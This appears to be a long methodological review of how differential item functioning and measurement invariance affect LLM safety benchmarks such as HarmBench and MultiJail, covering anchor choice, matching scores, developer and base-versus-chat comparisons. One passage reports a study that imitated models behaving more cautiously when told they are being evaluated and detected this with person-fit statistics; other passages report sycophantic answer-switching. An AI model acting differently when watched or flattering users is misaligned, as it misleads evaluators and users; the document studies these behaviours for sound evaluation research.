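logit P(pass) = aⱼ[θᵢ − (bⱼ + γ_g + τⱼ_g)]

Here θᵢ is the ability of model i, and aⱼ and bⱼ are the discrimination and usual difficulty of item j. The overall difficulty γ_g applies to every item in group g, and τⱼ_g (tau) is the extra difficulty of item j in that group, which is its DIF. Now add any constant c to every item's shift and subtract it from the overall difficulty:

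bⱼ + (γ_g − c) + (τⱼ_g + c) = bⱼ + γ_g + τⱼ_g

Every predicted probability stays the same, so the fit does too. One analyst may conclude that the whole test is harder in Swahili, with a few prompts as exceptions, while another may conclude that Swahili adds no general difficulty but most of the prompts are biased. More data would not help, because both descriptions predict the same responses. Adding c to both γ_g and the ability of every model in the group also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an analyst cannot tell from the responses whether the language is harder or all the models share a loss of safety.

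The analyst breaks the tie by assuming that one item, the anchor, has a shift of zero. Wallin and Huang show what happens if this assumption is wrong. In their example, five items discriminate equally, and the first three are unbiased. A positive shift makes an item easier for the second group. The last row of the table shows a common alternative, which sets the average shift to zero.

| Assumption | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Second group's mean ability |
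|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 to 3 are anchors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | true value |
| Item 5 is the anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 too high |
| Shifts average zero | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.28 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.28 too high |

With item 5 as the anchor, the most biased item appears unbiased and the three sound items appear biased. The responses do establish how items compare with one another. In every row, item 5 is 0.2 easier than item 4 for the second group, relative to the first group. But we cannot tell from that comparison which of the two is biased.

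Mantel-Haenszel and logistic screens also depend on anchors. The analyst never names any, but the matching score serves as the anchor. *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* (2022) explains that a total score matches respondents well only if no items have DIF or the biases cancel out. *Anchor Point Selection* (2021) warns that when the biases do not cancel, using all the other items as anchors produces many more false alarms.

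### Ways to choose anchors

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* uses as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks vary least across languages. It aligns each language's scale with English using these anchors and tests the remaining items. However, if translation into Swahili made every item harder by 0.5, the ranks would not change, so they would not reveal the shift. The items with the most stable ranks are those that shift with the majority, so they are unbiased only if the majority of items are unbiased.

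Sparse methods assume instead that most items have no DIF. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (Wallin, Chen and Moustaki, 2023) describes DIF detection without known anchors as ill-posed without some such assumption. One version chooses the constant that minimizes the sum of the absolute shifts. If all items discriminate equally, this sets the median shift to zero. In the five-item example, the sum is 1.4 for the correct solution and 2.6 for the wrong anchor, so the method succeeds. Like alignment, it fails if most items share the same bias.

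A horseshoe prior reflects a similar assumption, pulling most shifts towards zero while letting a few remain large. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* combines this prior with 40 anchors. The researchers discarded prompts with safety rates below 5% or above 95%, then chose the 40 remaining prompts with the lowest average Lord's statistic. A tight prior keeps the anchors' shifts near zero but doesn't fix them at zero.

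The study reports that the horseshoe prior separates overall difficulty from item shifts better than a normal prior, since the correlation between a language's overall difficulty and its average shift is 0.08 with the horseshoe and −0.19 with the normal prior. This is weak evidence because the correlation has a standard error of about 0.35 with only nine languages other than English, and even a correlation of zero would not show that the scale has the right zero point.

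Purification starts with all items as anchors, removes those that show DIF, re-estimates ability from the rest, and repeats until the set of anchors stops changing. In the five-item example, the first round gives the shifts in the table's last row. A cutoff of 0.3 would remove items 4 and 5, and the second round would give the correct scale. If three items had shifts of 0.8 and two had none, the first round would give 0.32 for the three biased items and −0.48 for the two unbiased ones. A cutoff of 0.4 would then remove the unbiased items, and the procedure would stop with the three biased items as anchors.

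Purification failed for MultiJail for another reason. No prompt with a moderate safety rate was stable in all ten languages, so the procedure left no anchors. Choosing a small set of the best-ranked items avoids this outcome and may also be more accurate. In simulations in *Using restricted factor analysis to select anchor items* (2018), only 0.68% of the anchors had DIF when researchers chose the best-ranked 20% of items. An iterative procedure chose the most contaminated anchors in most conditions. But too few anchors align the two scales imprecisely.

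### The circularity, and how to test it

In each of these methods, the analyst chooses anchors from the same data they are about to test. An item qualifies as an anchor because it shows little DIF on a provisional scale, but that scale is correct only if the anchors have little DIF.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* examined the problem with artificial data in which the prompts with DIF were known. The researchers generated 300 datasets for each condition and used their method to select 40 anchors in each. The table shows the percentage of selected anchors that had DIF.

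| Prompts with DIF | Random choice | DIF equally in both directions | DIF all in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 40% | 40% | 2% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 4% | 60% |

When the biases balance, the method works well even if half the prompts have DIF. When half the prompts are all harder in the other languages, it does worse than choosing anchors at random. When the researchers simulated a mixture of directions like the one in their results, 27% of anchors were contaminated at the highest level of DIF. They took that mixture from estimates that already relied on their anchors, so they describe this result as a consistency check rather than independent validation.

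They also compared their anchors with other prompts using logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel tests. The anchors showed less DIF on both, although logistic regression still found non-uniform DIF for the average anchor in three of nine languages. These tests use different formulas but the same responses, and they match on the total score, so all the tests would miss a bias shared by most prompts.

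Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, divided the owners of several thousand models into two halves. They selected items with low DIF using one half and used them to score models from the other, then swapped the halves. If an item showed low DIF in one half only by chance, that result would not carry over to the other. However, splitting cannot detect a bias that affects most items, because the bias would appear in both halves.

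Only evidence from outside the responses can show which items work the same way across groups and can therefore serve as anchors. For comparisons between languages, bilingual reviewers could choose prompts that mean the same thing and are equally menacing in both languages before anyone runs the models. For comparisons between developers, people who do not know which model wrote a response could check whether the automated judge applies the same standard to both groups. Such evidence is also fallible, but its errors need not follow the benchmark's bias. Wallin and Huang also recommend repeating the analysis with several plausible sets of anchors. If the flagged items change with the anchors, the analyst should report that instead of choosing the version that fits best.

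The choice of anchors also adds uncertainty, so confidence intervals that treat the selected anchors as known in advance are usually too narrow. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*, developed intervals and tests that need no chosen anchors, but their method relies on the correct scale being the one with the smallest sum of absolute shifts.

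### Matching on too broad or too narrow a score

Good anchors do not prevent false signs of DIF if the matching score mixes several abilities. Suppose models from developer A refuse 90% of HarmBench's 298 standard and contextual requests and 50% of its 100 copyright requests, while those from developer B refuse 80% of both. All the models score about 80% overall, so they would be matched as equally able. A would then appear to be ahead by 10 points on the standard and contextual requests, and B by 30 points on copyright. These gaps would look like DIF even if each item measures its own ability in the same way for both developers, because models with equal totals can differ in ability on each part.

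Matching on a score for each category is the obvious remedy, and it removed most of the flags in Stewart and colleagues' analysis. But a narrower score can hide real differences between groups. Suppose one developer trained its models on requests resembling HarmBench's 67 cybercrime items, which made each of those items 0.8 easier on the logistic scale than the models' general readiness to refuse would predict. If all items discriminate equally, matching on all 398 items gives the cybercrime items a shift of about 0.67 and the rest about −0.13. Matching on the cybercrime items alone gives them a shift of zero, because the extra 0.8 is counted as higher ability on cybercrime items.

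The identification problem also arises within a single category. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that their category scores come from the same items they tested and could have absorbed real differences between developers. An analyst can instead match on a separate benchmark of cybercrime requests that the training did not cover, provided that benchmark is free of differential item functioning (DIF).

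Matching on many dimensions carries a similar risk. Zheng and Yang adjusted for up to 128 dimensions of ability before looking for differences between model families. They did not use family labels to find these dimensions, but adjusting for a dimension that mainly separated one family from the others would still hide some of that family's DIF.

### Screening many groups at once

MultiJail's prompts have 2,835 possible shifts across the nine languages besides English. Testing each separately would waste information, because a badly written prompt may have shifts in several languages. Regularized methods estimate all the shifts together and penalize large ones. A lasso penalty adds up their absolute values and sets many estimates to exactly zero. A group penalty treats all the shifts of one item as a unit, so it tends to keep or remove them together. An estimated shift of zero does not prove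 that the true shift is zero, because the penalty is designed to produce zeros.

*Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, introduces a penalty that identifies both the items with differential item functioning (DIF) and the groups responsible for it. In the dissertation's simulations, this penalty detected small differences that the ordinary lasso missed.

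The dissertation also treats prompt configurations, such as different orders or formats of the answer options, as groups. Its data cover five open-weight models and 6,005 configurations, far too many to estimate a separate shift for every item in each configuration. Its method, PrismEval, instead estimates the general effect of each prompt feature, then how much each item varies around those effects. Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were more sensitive than others. A small set of tasks had unusual shifts in difficulty, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in the tasks. A configuration can change both task difficulty and model ability, so this analysis also needs assumptions to separate them.

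## Developers, and open-weight against closed models

Stewart and colleagues applied the Mantel-Haenszel and logistic screens to two HarmBench comparisons chosen in advance, OpenAI against Anthropic and closed against open-weight models. Average scores are a poor guide to the results. OpenAI's 21 models and Anthropic's 11 have almost the same average (0.866 and 0.889), but models of equal estimated ability from the two developers differ on several items. No item passes the family-wise cutoff in the comparison of closed and open-weight models, even though the 48 closed models average 0.776 and the 33 open-weight models average 0.507.

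### How many items differ

The table compares matching the models on one score for all 398 items with matching them on a separate score for each of HarmBench's three categories. The strict counts are items above the family-wise cutoff, by Mantel-Haenszel and then by logistic regression. The lenient counts are items above their own 5% cutoff in the Mantel-Haenszel screen.

| Matching score | Items | Lenient flags expected by chance | OpenAI–Anthropic, strict | OpenAI–Anthropic, lenient | Closed–open, strict | Closed–open, lenient |
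|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 398 | 20 | 13 / 17 | 94 | 0 / 0 | 41 |
| Standard | 199 | 10 | 0 / 2 | 27 | 0 / 0 | 13 |
| Contextual | 99 | 5 | 1 / 0 | 16 | 0 / 0 | 8 |
| Copyright | 100 | 5 | 0 / 0 | 7 | 0 / 0 | 16 |

Matching on separate scores reduces the strict flags between the two developers from 13 to 1 with Mantel-Haenszel and from 17 to 2 with logistic regression. Matching on seven harm domains leaves 2 and 5 flags, respectively. All of these are in cybercrime, except one logistic regression flag in misinformation. Comparing closed with open-weight models produces no strict flags under any of the matching scores.

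Each category has its own family-wise cutoff, so the chance of at least one false flag is about 14% across three categories and 30% across seven domains. The one contextual item is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the developers. The lenient flags fall from 94 to 50, much less than the strict ones do, and remain well above the 20 expected by chance.

### OpenAI against Anthropic

The drop in flags could be due to aggregation, in which matching on the total score mixes several abilities, or to real differences between the developers that the category scores absorb. Stewart and colleagues say their results are consistent with aggregation but do not rule out real differences.

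The copyright items fit the first explanation well. With models matched on copyright alone, 7 of the 100 items exceed their lenient cutoffs, close to the 5 expected by chance. The standard and contextual items fit it less well. Of these 298 items, 43 still exceed their cutoffs, compared with about 15 expected by chance, and aggregation across the three categories cannot explain the excess.

Matching models on their cybercrime score hides any general advantage on such requests, so the items that remain flagged must differ from other cybercrime items, perhaps because the two developers set different limits for a particular kind of request. Only two to four of the 67 items are flagged, which is too few to support a claim about either developer's policy, but those prompts and the responses to them are worth reading.

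Three features of the data limit what the developer comparison can show:

- **Few failures.** These models pass so often that the average item has only about four failures among all 32 of them. Many items can hardly reveal a difference, so the screen mostly tests the minority that several models fail.
- **Related models.** Anthropic's 11 entries include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 twice each, with and without extended reasoning, so they represent only nine models.
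- **The judges.** GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B grade every response, and both are also among the 81 models tested. If GPT-4o favoured the style of OpenAI's refusals equally on every item, OpenAI's estimated ability would rise and no item would be flagged.

Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original classifier, which would have checked the judges directly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' dataset has too few Anthropic models (six) to settle the question either.

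### Does the gap between closed and open-weight models reflect safety?

The absence of strict flags could mean that HarmBench measures both groups on a common scale and the 27-point gap is real, or that the screen was too weak to find the items that differ.

The screen was certainly weak for single items, because the two groups differ so much in ability that few models can be compared directly. Suppose the lowest of the three ability bands has 7 closed and 20 open-weight models, the middle band 16 and 11, and the highest 25 and 2. For an item that half of the models in each band pass, the log odds ratio has a standard error of about 0.54. With the family-wise cutoff of 3.8 standard errors from the previous section's simplified calculation, the item would be flagged only if the pass rates of matched closed and open-weight models were at least as far apart as about 74% and 26%. Even the lenient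 cutoff would require a difference of about 63% to 37%.

The 41 lenient flags are only weak evidence of differences below the strict cutoff, because the items are not independent. Models that resist one kind of request tend to resist similar ones. If the items were independent, the number of false flags would have a standard deviation of about 4, and 41 would be far above the expected 20. If the flags had an average correlation of only 0.02, the standard deviation would be 13, and 41 would be unremarkable.

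Most of the excess is in copyright, where 16 items exceed their cutoffs even after matching on the copyright score. A larger model may have memorised a text that a smaller one did not, and a hosted service may block long quotations from some works, so the copyright excess may have little to do with how readily the models refuse. The copyright items also probably depend on one another, so the 16 flags are not 16 independent pieces of evidence.

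The comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic produced 13 strict flags with fewer than half as many models, so weakness is only part of the explanation. Another likely reason is that each developer's models share training methods, whereas the closed and open-weight groups each combine many developers whose peculiarities partly cancel out.

A more powerful screen would still not show whether the 27-point gap is real. The screen compares models with about the same total score, so any items that favour closed models must be roughly balanced by items that favour open-weight ones. Item-specific differences therefore cannot explain much of the gap between the averages. A shift shared by all the items could explain it, such as a judge that is stricter with open-weight models throughout, but matching on total score would hide such a shift completely.

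The result therefore supports only the claim that the gap is broadly similar in size across HarmBench's items, as far as a coarse screen can detect. Treating the gap as a difference in safety also requires evidence that the judges apply the same standard to both groups, such as a blind check by human graders.

### "Closed" and "open-weight" are mixed categories

Even if the gap is real, access may not be its cause. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models together average 0.874. If all of them count as closed, the other 16 closed models must average about 0.58 to produce the closed group's overall average of 0.776. That is only 7 points above the open-weight average, so most of the gap comes from these two developers' models.

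The two groups also don't cleanly separate closed from open-weight models. OpenAI's 21 models include gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download. Of the full list of 81 models, at least 38 have downloadable weights, including those from Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral, IBM and Ai2. At most 43 can be strictly closed, so the "closed" group of 48 must contain at least five open-weight models. Stewart and colleagues' labels, "closed/API" and "open-weight-like", allow for this, but the result is not a comparison of strictly closed models with downloadable ones.

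If gpt-oss is in the open-weight group instead, the remaining closed models average at most 0.63 and the gap between the two groups is at most 12 points, so the conclusion about the two developers hardly changes.

Open-weight models also differ in what their developers disclose. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for researchers who use language models to rate words, distinguishes commercial, open-weight and research-based models. It notes that an open-weight model's training data may be unknown, so users cannot rule out that the model was trained on the test. Researchers therefore cannot tell from access to the weights alone whether a developer trained on HarmBench prompts. Ai2 releases the training data for its OLMo models, so researchers can search it for those prompts directly.

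Whether a model is open-weight or closed is also confounded with its age and size. The models in the pool date from June 2023 (a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo) to November 2025 (GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, among others), and they range from fewer than ten billion parameters to very large. Stewart and colleagues used a leaderboard release current in June 2026, but the pool has no models from that year. Newer models may have closed the gap, widened it, or made HarmBench as saturated as the other refusal datasets.

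### What a hosted service can add to a model

How an evaluator accesses a model could itself affect scores, because testing a closed model means testing a service built around it. The developer may place a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) before the user's request, and a separate filter may block some requests or responses. The developer may also change the prompt or the filter without changing the model's name.

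Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a system prompt to imitate models that behave better when tested. The prompt told language models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. On HarmBench's standard items, this raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 on the logistic scale. For an item with a discrimination of 1, that would raise a pass rate of 50% to 84%.

The researchers then looked for the change with a person-fit statistic, which flags a model whose pattern of passes and failures is unlikely given its estimated ability. With the false-positive rate set at 10%, the statistic flagged 35% of the runs in which the instruction applied to every item and 90% of those in which it applied only to the model's weakest harm category.

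Differential item functioning (DIF) screens also miss biases that affect all items equally. If every closed service had a hidden instruction that made its model more cautious on all requests, closed models would appear more able as a group. A filter that covered only one kind of request, such as those about weapons, would be easier to detect because it would make those items unusually easy for closed models.

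Whether such a shift is an error depends on whether the respondent is the model or the whole service. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers cares about the service, including its filters, so the higher score reflects a real difference. For a researcher studying whether a developer's training produces safer models, the filters are a source of bias. No published study appears to have measured how much hidden filters or system prompts contribute to the HarmBench scores of closed services.

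The HELM Safety pool lists two of IBM's open-weight Granite 4.0 models both with and without a "guardian", a separate model that screens for harmful content. Comparing the two versions of each model item by item would show whether the filter shifts all items about equally or mainly those in certain categories. Two models are too few to show what filters do in general, but in these pairs the evaluator knows exactly what was added.

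Open-weight models can also be run through hosted services. Several open-weight entries in the pool have "fp8" in their names, which means the weights are stored as 8-bit numbers to save memory. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list such compression, software differences and the routing of requests to different providers among the causes of unannounced changes in a service. To isolate the effect of hosting, an evaluator could run the same open-weight model locally and through a hosted service.

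Closed models are harder to recheck later than open-weight ones. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a study of one-word answers from 105 language models, notes that researchers can no longer measure retired models through commercial channels, so it proposes a public archive of responses. Once a developer withdraws a closed model, researchers can test a new judge or set of anchors only on the model's saved responses.

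### Nearly equal totals can hide opposite responses

Group averages also hide differences between individual models. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied 1,348 open-weight models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. A version of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini got 3,253 items right, and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 got 3,239 right. The totals differ by 14, but on 2,158 items one model was right and the other wrong.

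That number should be compared with the disagreement expected by chance. Two models that each answered every item correctly with a probability of 0.56, independently of each other, would disagree on about 2,800 items, so a large count does not by itself show that items favour particular models.

To find systematic patterns, Luo and colleagues used a latent space item response model, which places models and items on a shared two-dimensional map:

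logit P(pass) = θ + β − d

Here θ is the model's overall performance, β is the item's easiness, and d is the distance between the model and the item on the map. For given values of θ and β, the closer an item is to a model, the more likely the model is to pass it. Two models with the same θ can therefore have very different chances of passing the same item.

The map showed that many models favour particular answers. On Web of Lies, a set of 250 yes-or-no logic puzzles, BgGPT got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Their scores, 49% and 51%, are nearly identical, although the two models never got the same item right.

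Such tendencies can strongly affect rankings. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of answer preferences from the scores, the Phi model fell from rank 396 to 814 and the DeepSeek model rose from 344 to 97. The median model moved 61 places. This adjustment does not necessarily make the ranking fairer. In a separate experiment with 17 models, correcting for preferences among answer labels lowered the rank correlation with a ranking based on the full text of the answers from 0.98 to 0.88.

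On a safety test with equal numbers of harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful, a model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing would both score 50%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models with such similar abilities that a 40-item test could not separate them on any of eight benchmarks. These pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 of 5,067 items, or about 21%. Independent responses would produce roughly the same rate if both models passed each item 88% of the time, so this disagreement does not establish systematic differences between the models.

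Such preferences distort comparisons between groups when most models in a group share them. For example, a DIF screen will flag many items if one developer's models lean towards "Yes" and another's towards "No". Preferences that vary at random within both groups make individual models differ greatly but leave the group comparison sound.

### Do developers' models share the same factors?

Screening items does not test whether the groups have the same factor structure. Stewart and colleagues estimated abilities from a structure fitted to all 81 models together. The screens could flag no items even if standard and contextual refusals were almost one trait in closed models and two separate traits in open-weight ones.

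The largest factor analysis of language models, by Hardy and colleagues, does not answer this question either. It covers more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which includes six capability benchmarks and no safety benchmarks. The entries date from March 2025 or earlier, and all are open-weight, so they cannot be used to compare open-weight models with closed ones.

In a separate analysis, Hardy and colleagues estimated how much of the variance in benchmark scores different factors explained. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks explained 43%, the account that uploaded the model (the "contributor") 8.6%, architecture 4.2%, and deployment 1.9%. "Deployment" here means the model's type of tuning and format, not whether access is open or closed. When the analysis included model size, the gap between contributor and architecture narrowed, with contributor explaining 7.8%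 and architecture 6.3%.

These percentages do not measure non-invariance, because both could include real differences in ability. The 8.6% comes from some contributors' models doing better or worse than others' across all the benchmarks. Another 3.7% comes from contributors' models doing relatively well on some benchmarks and poorly on others. Unequal intercepts would produce that pattern, but so would a real difference in skill, for example if one contributor specialised in mathematics.

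Hardy and colleagues did not run a multi-group test. Their regression model assumes invariance at the item level, because it lets contributors differ in ability but gives each item the same difficulty and discrimination for all contributors. Their preferred structure, a general factor plus one factor per benchmark, had a median CFI of only 0.80 across repeated samples of items. A multi-group test would therefore start from a structure that fits below the usual standard of 0.95, although they argue that such cutoffs do not apply to data of this size.

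*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports 17 refits of its factor analysis, each leaving out one developer. In 13 of them, every factor kept a congruence of at least 0.90 with the original. This suggests that most developers were not essential to the structure, but it is only a partial check because it doesn't show that the structure holds within any one developer's models.

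The leaderboard data could support a multi-group test if the analyst grouped entries by the family of the underlying model. The 4,281 usable entries form 54 such groups, with an average of about 79 entries each. The largest groups could be big enough to compare loadings, provided the analyst accounts for the many entries that descend from the same original model. Grouping by contributor would leave far too few entries per group, since the 878 contributors average about five each.

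## Base models against chat models

A developer first trains a base model to continue text, then turns it into a chat model by training it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Comparing the two on a refusal test can show how this further training (post-training) affects safety only if both models treat the prompt as a request. A base model may instead add detail to the request or drift to another subject. The comparison can then fail at the configural level, before loadings are compared.

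Base models often follow instructions poorly even when they do well on knowledge tests. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), three base models scored 64.5% to 78.4% on MMLU but only 9.1% to 36.2% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow simple instructions such as word limits.

### Refusing harmful requests

A chat model usually passes a HarmBench item by declining. A base model can also pass because its continuation is too incoherent or irrelevant to be harmful. The direction of this error depends on the scoring rule. A judge that looks for harmful content will count an incoherent continuation as safe, but AdvBench's string matching will count it as unsafe because it contains no refusal phrase.

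*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) documents the first kind of error. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model that writes Hausa poorly, received 500 harmful prompts in Hausa. The judge counted every response as a refusal but rated 96.2% of them as low quality, and the model often failed to engage with the prompt. The model had already been through post-training, so the case is only an analogy, but a base model that cannot follow the request could get a perfect score in the same way.

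*LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests about US crimes, checked whether Gemma-2B, a small model, had low harm scores because it was unable to answer. It counted every response with the lowest harm score as a refusal, and by that count the model refused between 62.9% and 92.4% of requests, depending on the attack method. The count may include some non-answers. The model also gave detailed instructions when an attack succeeded, which is better evidence that it was able to answer.

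Base models can also produce real refusals. In *base llms refuse too*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter reports that a base model refused 100% of harmful requests when the prompt began by describing a helpful AI assistant, although many were "incompetent refusals". Another suggests that a base model would predict fewer scruples in a "henchman" than in an "assistant". A base model's refusal rate therefore depends partly on which character the prompt implies.

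*Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrites requests as unfinished texts for the base model to continue. A standard base model produced harmful continuations 44% of the time, compared with 11% for one trained on safer data. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) used the same test and found rates of 9.89% for its ordinary base model and 1.01% to 2.92% for two safer variants. Such tests suit comparisons among base models, but continuing an unfinished text is a different task from answering a direct request, so the 44% can't be compared directly with a chat model's failure rate on HarmBench.

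### Multiple-choice truthfulness and bias

Multiple-choice results are easier to compare between base and chat models because the evaluator can measure the probability a model gives to each option, and so gets an answer from every model. A pass then means that the model gave the correct option the highest probability, though base and chat models may reach that option in different ways.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave identical prompts to five base models and their chat versions. Some prompts contained a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that C is the answer. They counted the cases in which a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the cue's wrong option with it. Llama-3.1-8B switched 11 times as a base model and about 5,950 times as a chat model. In three other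 families, the base model switched between 1.2% and 3.9% as often as its chat version. Only Qwen's base model switched more often than its chat version, 5,580 times compared with about 3,680.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that post-training largely shapes this susceptibility. However, a model that always chose A would never switch answers, so it would look perfectly resistant. Reporting each base model's accuracy without the cue, and how often it chose each letter, would help rule this out. The count also excludes questions a model got wrong without the cue, so each model is in effect scored on a different set of questions.

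The Qwen result shows that "base" is not a uniform category. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developer used chat models to filter the base model's training data and write some of it. They suggest this as a possible explanation for the result but could not test it.

Chat models have their own response biases. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 13 models, nearly all of them instruction-tuned, on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. Reversing the order of the answer options left only 19% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on the sexism questionnaire unchanged.

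Post-training may also change responses to some bias items more than others. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews evidence that instruction-tuned models show less bias when a prompt names a person's race, but still show it when the prompt only signals race through dialect. If post-training shifts responses to the first kind of item but not the second, the item intercepts differ between base and chat models, and a benchmark's result depends on its mix of items.

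### Over-refusal

A model passes an over-refusal item by answering a harmless request that looks harmful. If the judge only checks for a refusal, an incoherent continuation passes both this test and the test of harmful requests. The Hausa results are close to this case. The same Qwen model scored only 0.256 out of 1 for helpfulness on the harmless prompts, although its refusal rates looked almost ideal (100% of the harmful prompts and 9.6% of the harmless ones). The judge in *Safety Pretraining* separates helpful from unhelpful compliance, but both count as compliance in the over-refusal result.

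Incoherent output from base models could change the factor structure. HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard lie at opposite ends of the strictness factor among chat models, but incoherence would raise both scores among base models, so the two could correlate positively there. The shared factor would then be incoherence, and configural invariance would fail.

### An early comparison of the two groups

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, analysed 27 base and 26 chat models separately to see whether safety benchmarks mainly measure general capability. For each group, they used the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks as a capability score, which accounted for 78.3% of the variance among base models and 70.8% among chat models. They then correlated this score with each safety benchmark, where a positive correlation means that more capable models scored as safer or better.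 They wrote that their analysis "does not change markedly" with base models, but the results in their appendix are more mixed.

| Benchmark | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 0.642 | 0.787 |
| Sycophancy | −0.656 | −0.668 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.697 | 0.812 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers: truthful | 0.747 | 0.328 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers: informative | −0.491 | 0.231 |
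| HarmBench, direct requests | −0.655 | −0.182 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | −0.792 | −0.314 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 0.308 | −0.373 |

The HarmBench rows are consistent with weak base models looking safe because they cannot produce a usable harmful answer. Similarly, in the written TruthfulQA answers, more capable base models were more truthful but less informative, perhaps because they more often gave evasions such as "I have no comment", which count as truthful.

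With so few models, the individual differences are uncertain. The gap on direct HarmBench requests is about two standard errors and the gap on MT-Bench about one, by a standard approximation that treats the models as independent. The appendix also contains dozens of such comparisons, so a few large gaps would arise by chance.

Even identical correlations would not establish invariance, because correlations do not depend on averages or units. Adding 20 points to every chat model's score on one benchmark would change its intercept but no correlation. Doubling every chat model's distance from the group average on that benchmark would double its loading, and the correlations would still not change. A similar share of variance for the first component does not imply similar loadings either, since many patterns of loadings produce the same share. The component here came from capability benchmarks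 alone, so it provides no evidence about the factors behind the safety scores.

Ren and colleagues also standardised scores within each group, so their scores cannot be used to test whether intercepts are equal. They report that multiple-choice TruthfulQA accuracy rose more steeply with capability among chat models (a slope of 38.2) than among base models (30.8). This could reflect unequal loadings, but the two groups' capability scores have different units, so the slopes are not directly comparable.

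### How post-training can lower correlations

Correlations can differ between the groups even when the loadings are equal. The loading, which Sühr and colleagues write as Cov(X, ξ)/Var(ξ), is a slope and need not change when respondents become more alike. The standardised loading does change, because it also depends on the factor's standard deviation σ_ξ and the residual's standard deviation σ_ε:

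λ* = λσ_ξ / √(λ²σ_ξ² + σ_ε²)

Suppose eight benchmarks each have a loading of 0.10 and a residual standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups, and post-training halves the spread of the factor.

| | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the factor | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Loading | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Standardised loading | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Correlation between two benchmarks | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| First component's share of variance | 83% | 56% |

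An analyst who compared any of the last three rows would wrongly conclude that the benchmarks measure the factor differently in chat models, so analysts should compare unstandardised loadings instead. Reduced spread could also explain part of the weaker HarmBench correlations among chat models. If a single factor produces the BBQ correlation, reduced spread cannot explain its change of sign, because less spread moves a correlation towards zero but not past it.

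Ceiling effects create a further problem. For an item with a discrimination of 1, the pass rate rises by 0.25 per unit of ability where half the models pass, but by only 0.05 where 95% do. A factor analysis of pass rates would therefore find a much lower loading among chat models near the ceiling, even if the item's discrimination were the same for base and chat models. Item response models account for this change in slope.

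*Safety Pretraining* shows how a ceiling effect can hide real differences between models. After safety tuning, the standard model and the model trained on safer data both complied with almost no harmful requests. When both were then trained on harmless material such as mathematics problems, harmful compliance rose much more in the standard model. But not every chat model is near the ceiling. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of harmful queries.

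### A matched-pair design

A better comparison pairs each base model with its own chat version, which holds size, architecture and pretraining data constant. Ren and colleagues had almost the right models for this, since every chat model on their list has a base counterpart of the same size and line. Some versions differ, however. For Mistral 7B, the base model is version 0.1 and the chat model is version 0.2.

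Pairs are repeated measurements, so the table has the same layout as for languages, with one row per pair and separate columns for the base and chat scores. When the loadings are equal, the change in a pair's score is

x_chat − x_base = (ν_chat − ν_base) + λ(ξ_chat − ξ_base) + noise

A higher score on one benchmark may mean that the model became safer, or that post-training made the test easier to pass for another reason, such as familiarity with the format. Distinguishing these explanations requires several benchmarks, including anchors.

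Both models in each pair should answer in a shared format and in their own usual formats. The shared format keeps the items identical, and comparing results across formats shows whether they depend on the format. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) shows why this check is useful. Its prompts describe a fair coin that decides between a harmful and a harmless task, and it measures whether the model expects the harmless outcome too often. This test suits base models because it asks them to predict what comes next. Their bias stayed near zero at every size, with one mild exception, while most chat models leaned towards the harmless task. The chat format did not consistently strengthen the effect, so its special markers do not explain it.

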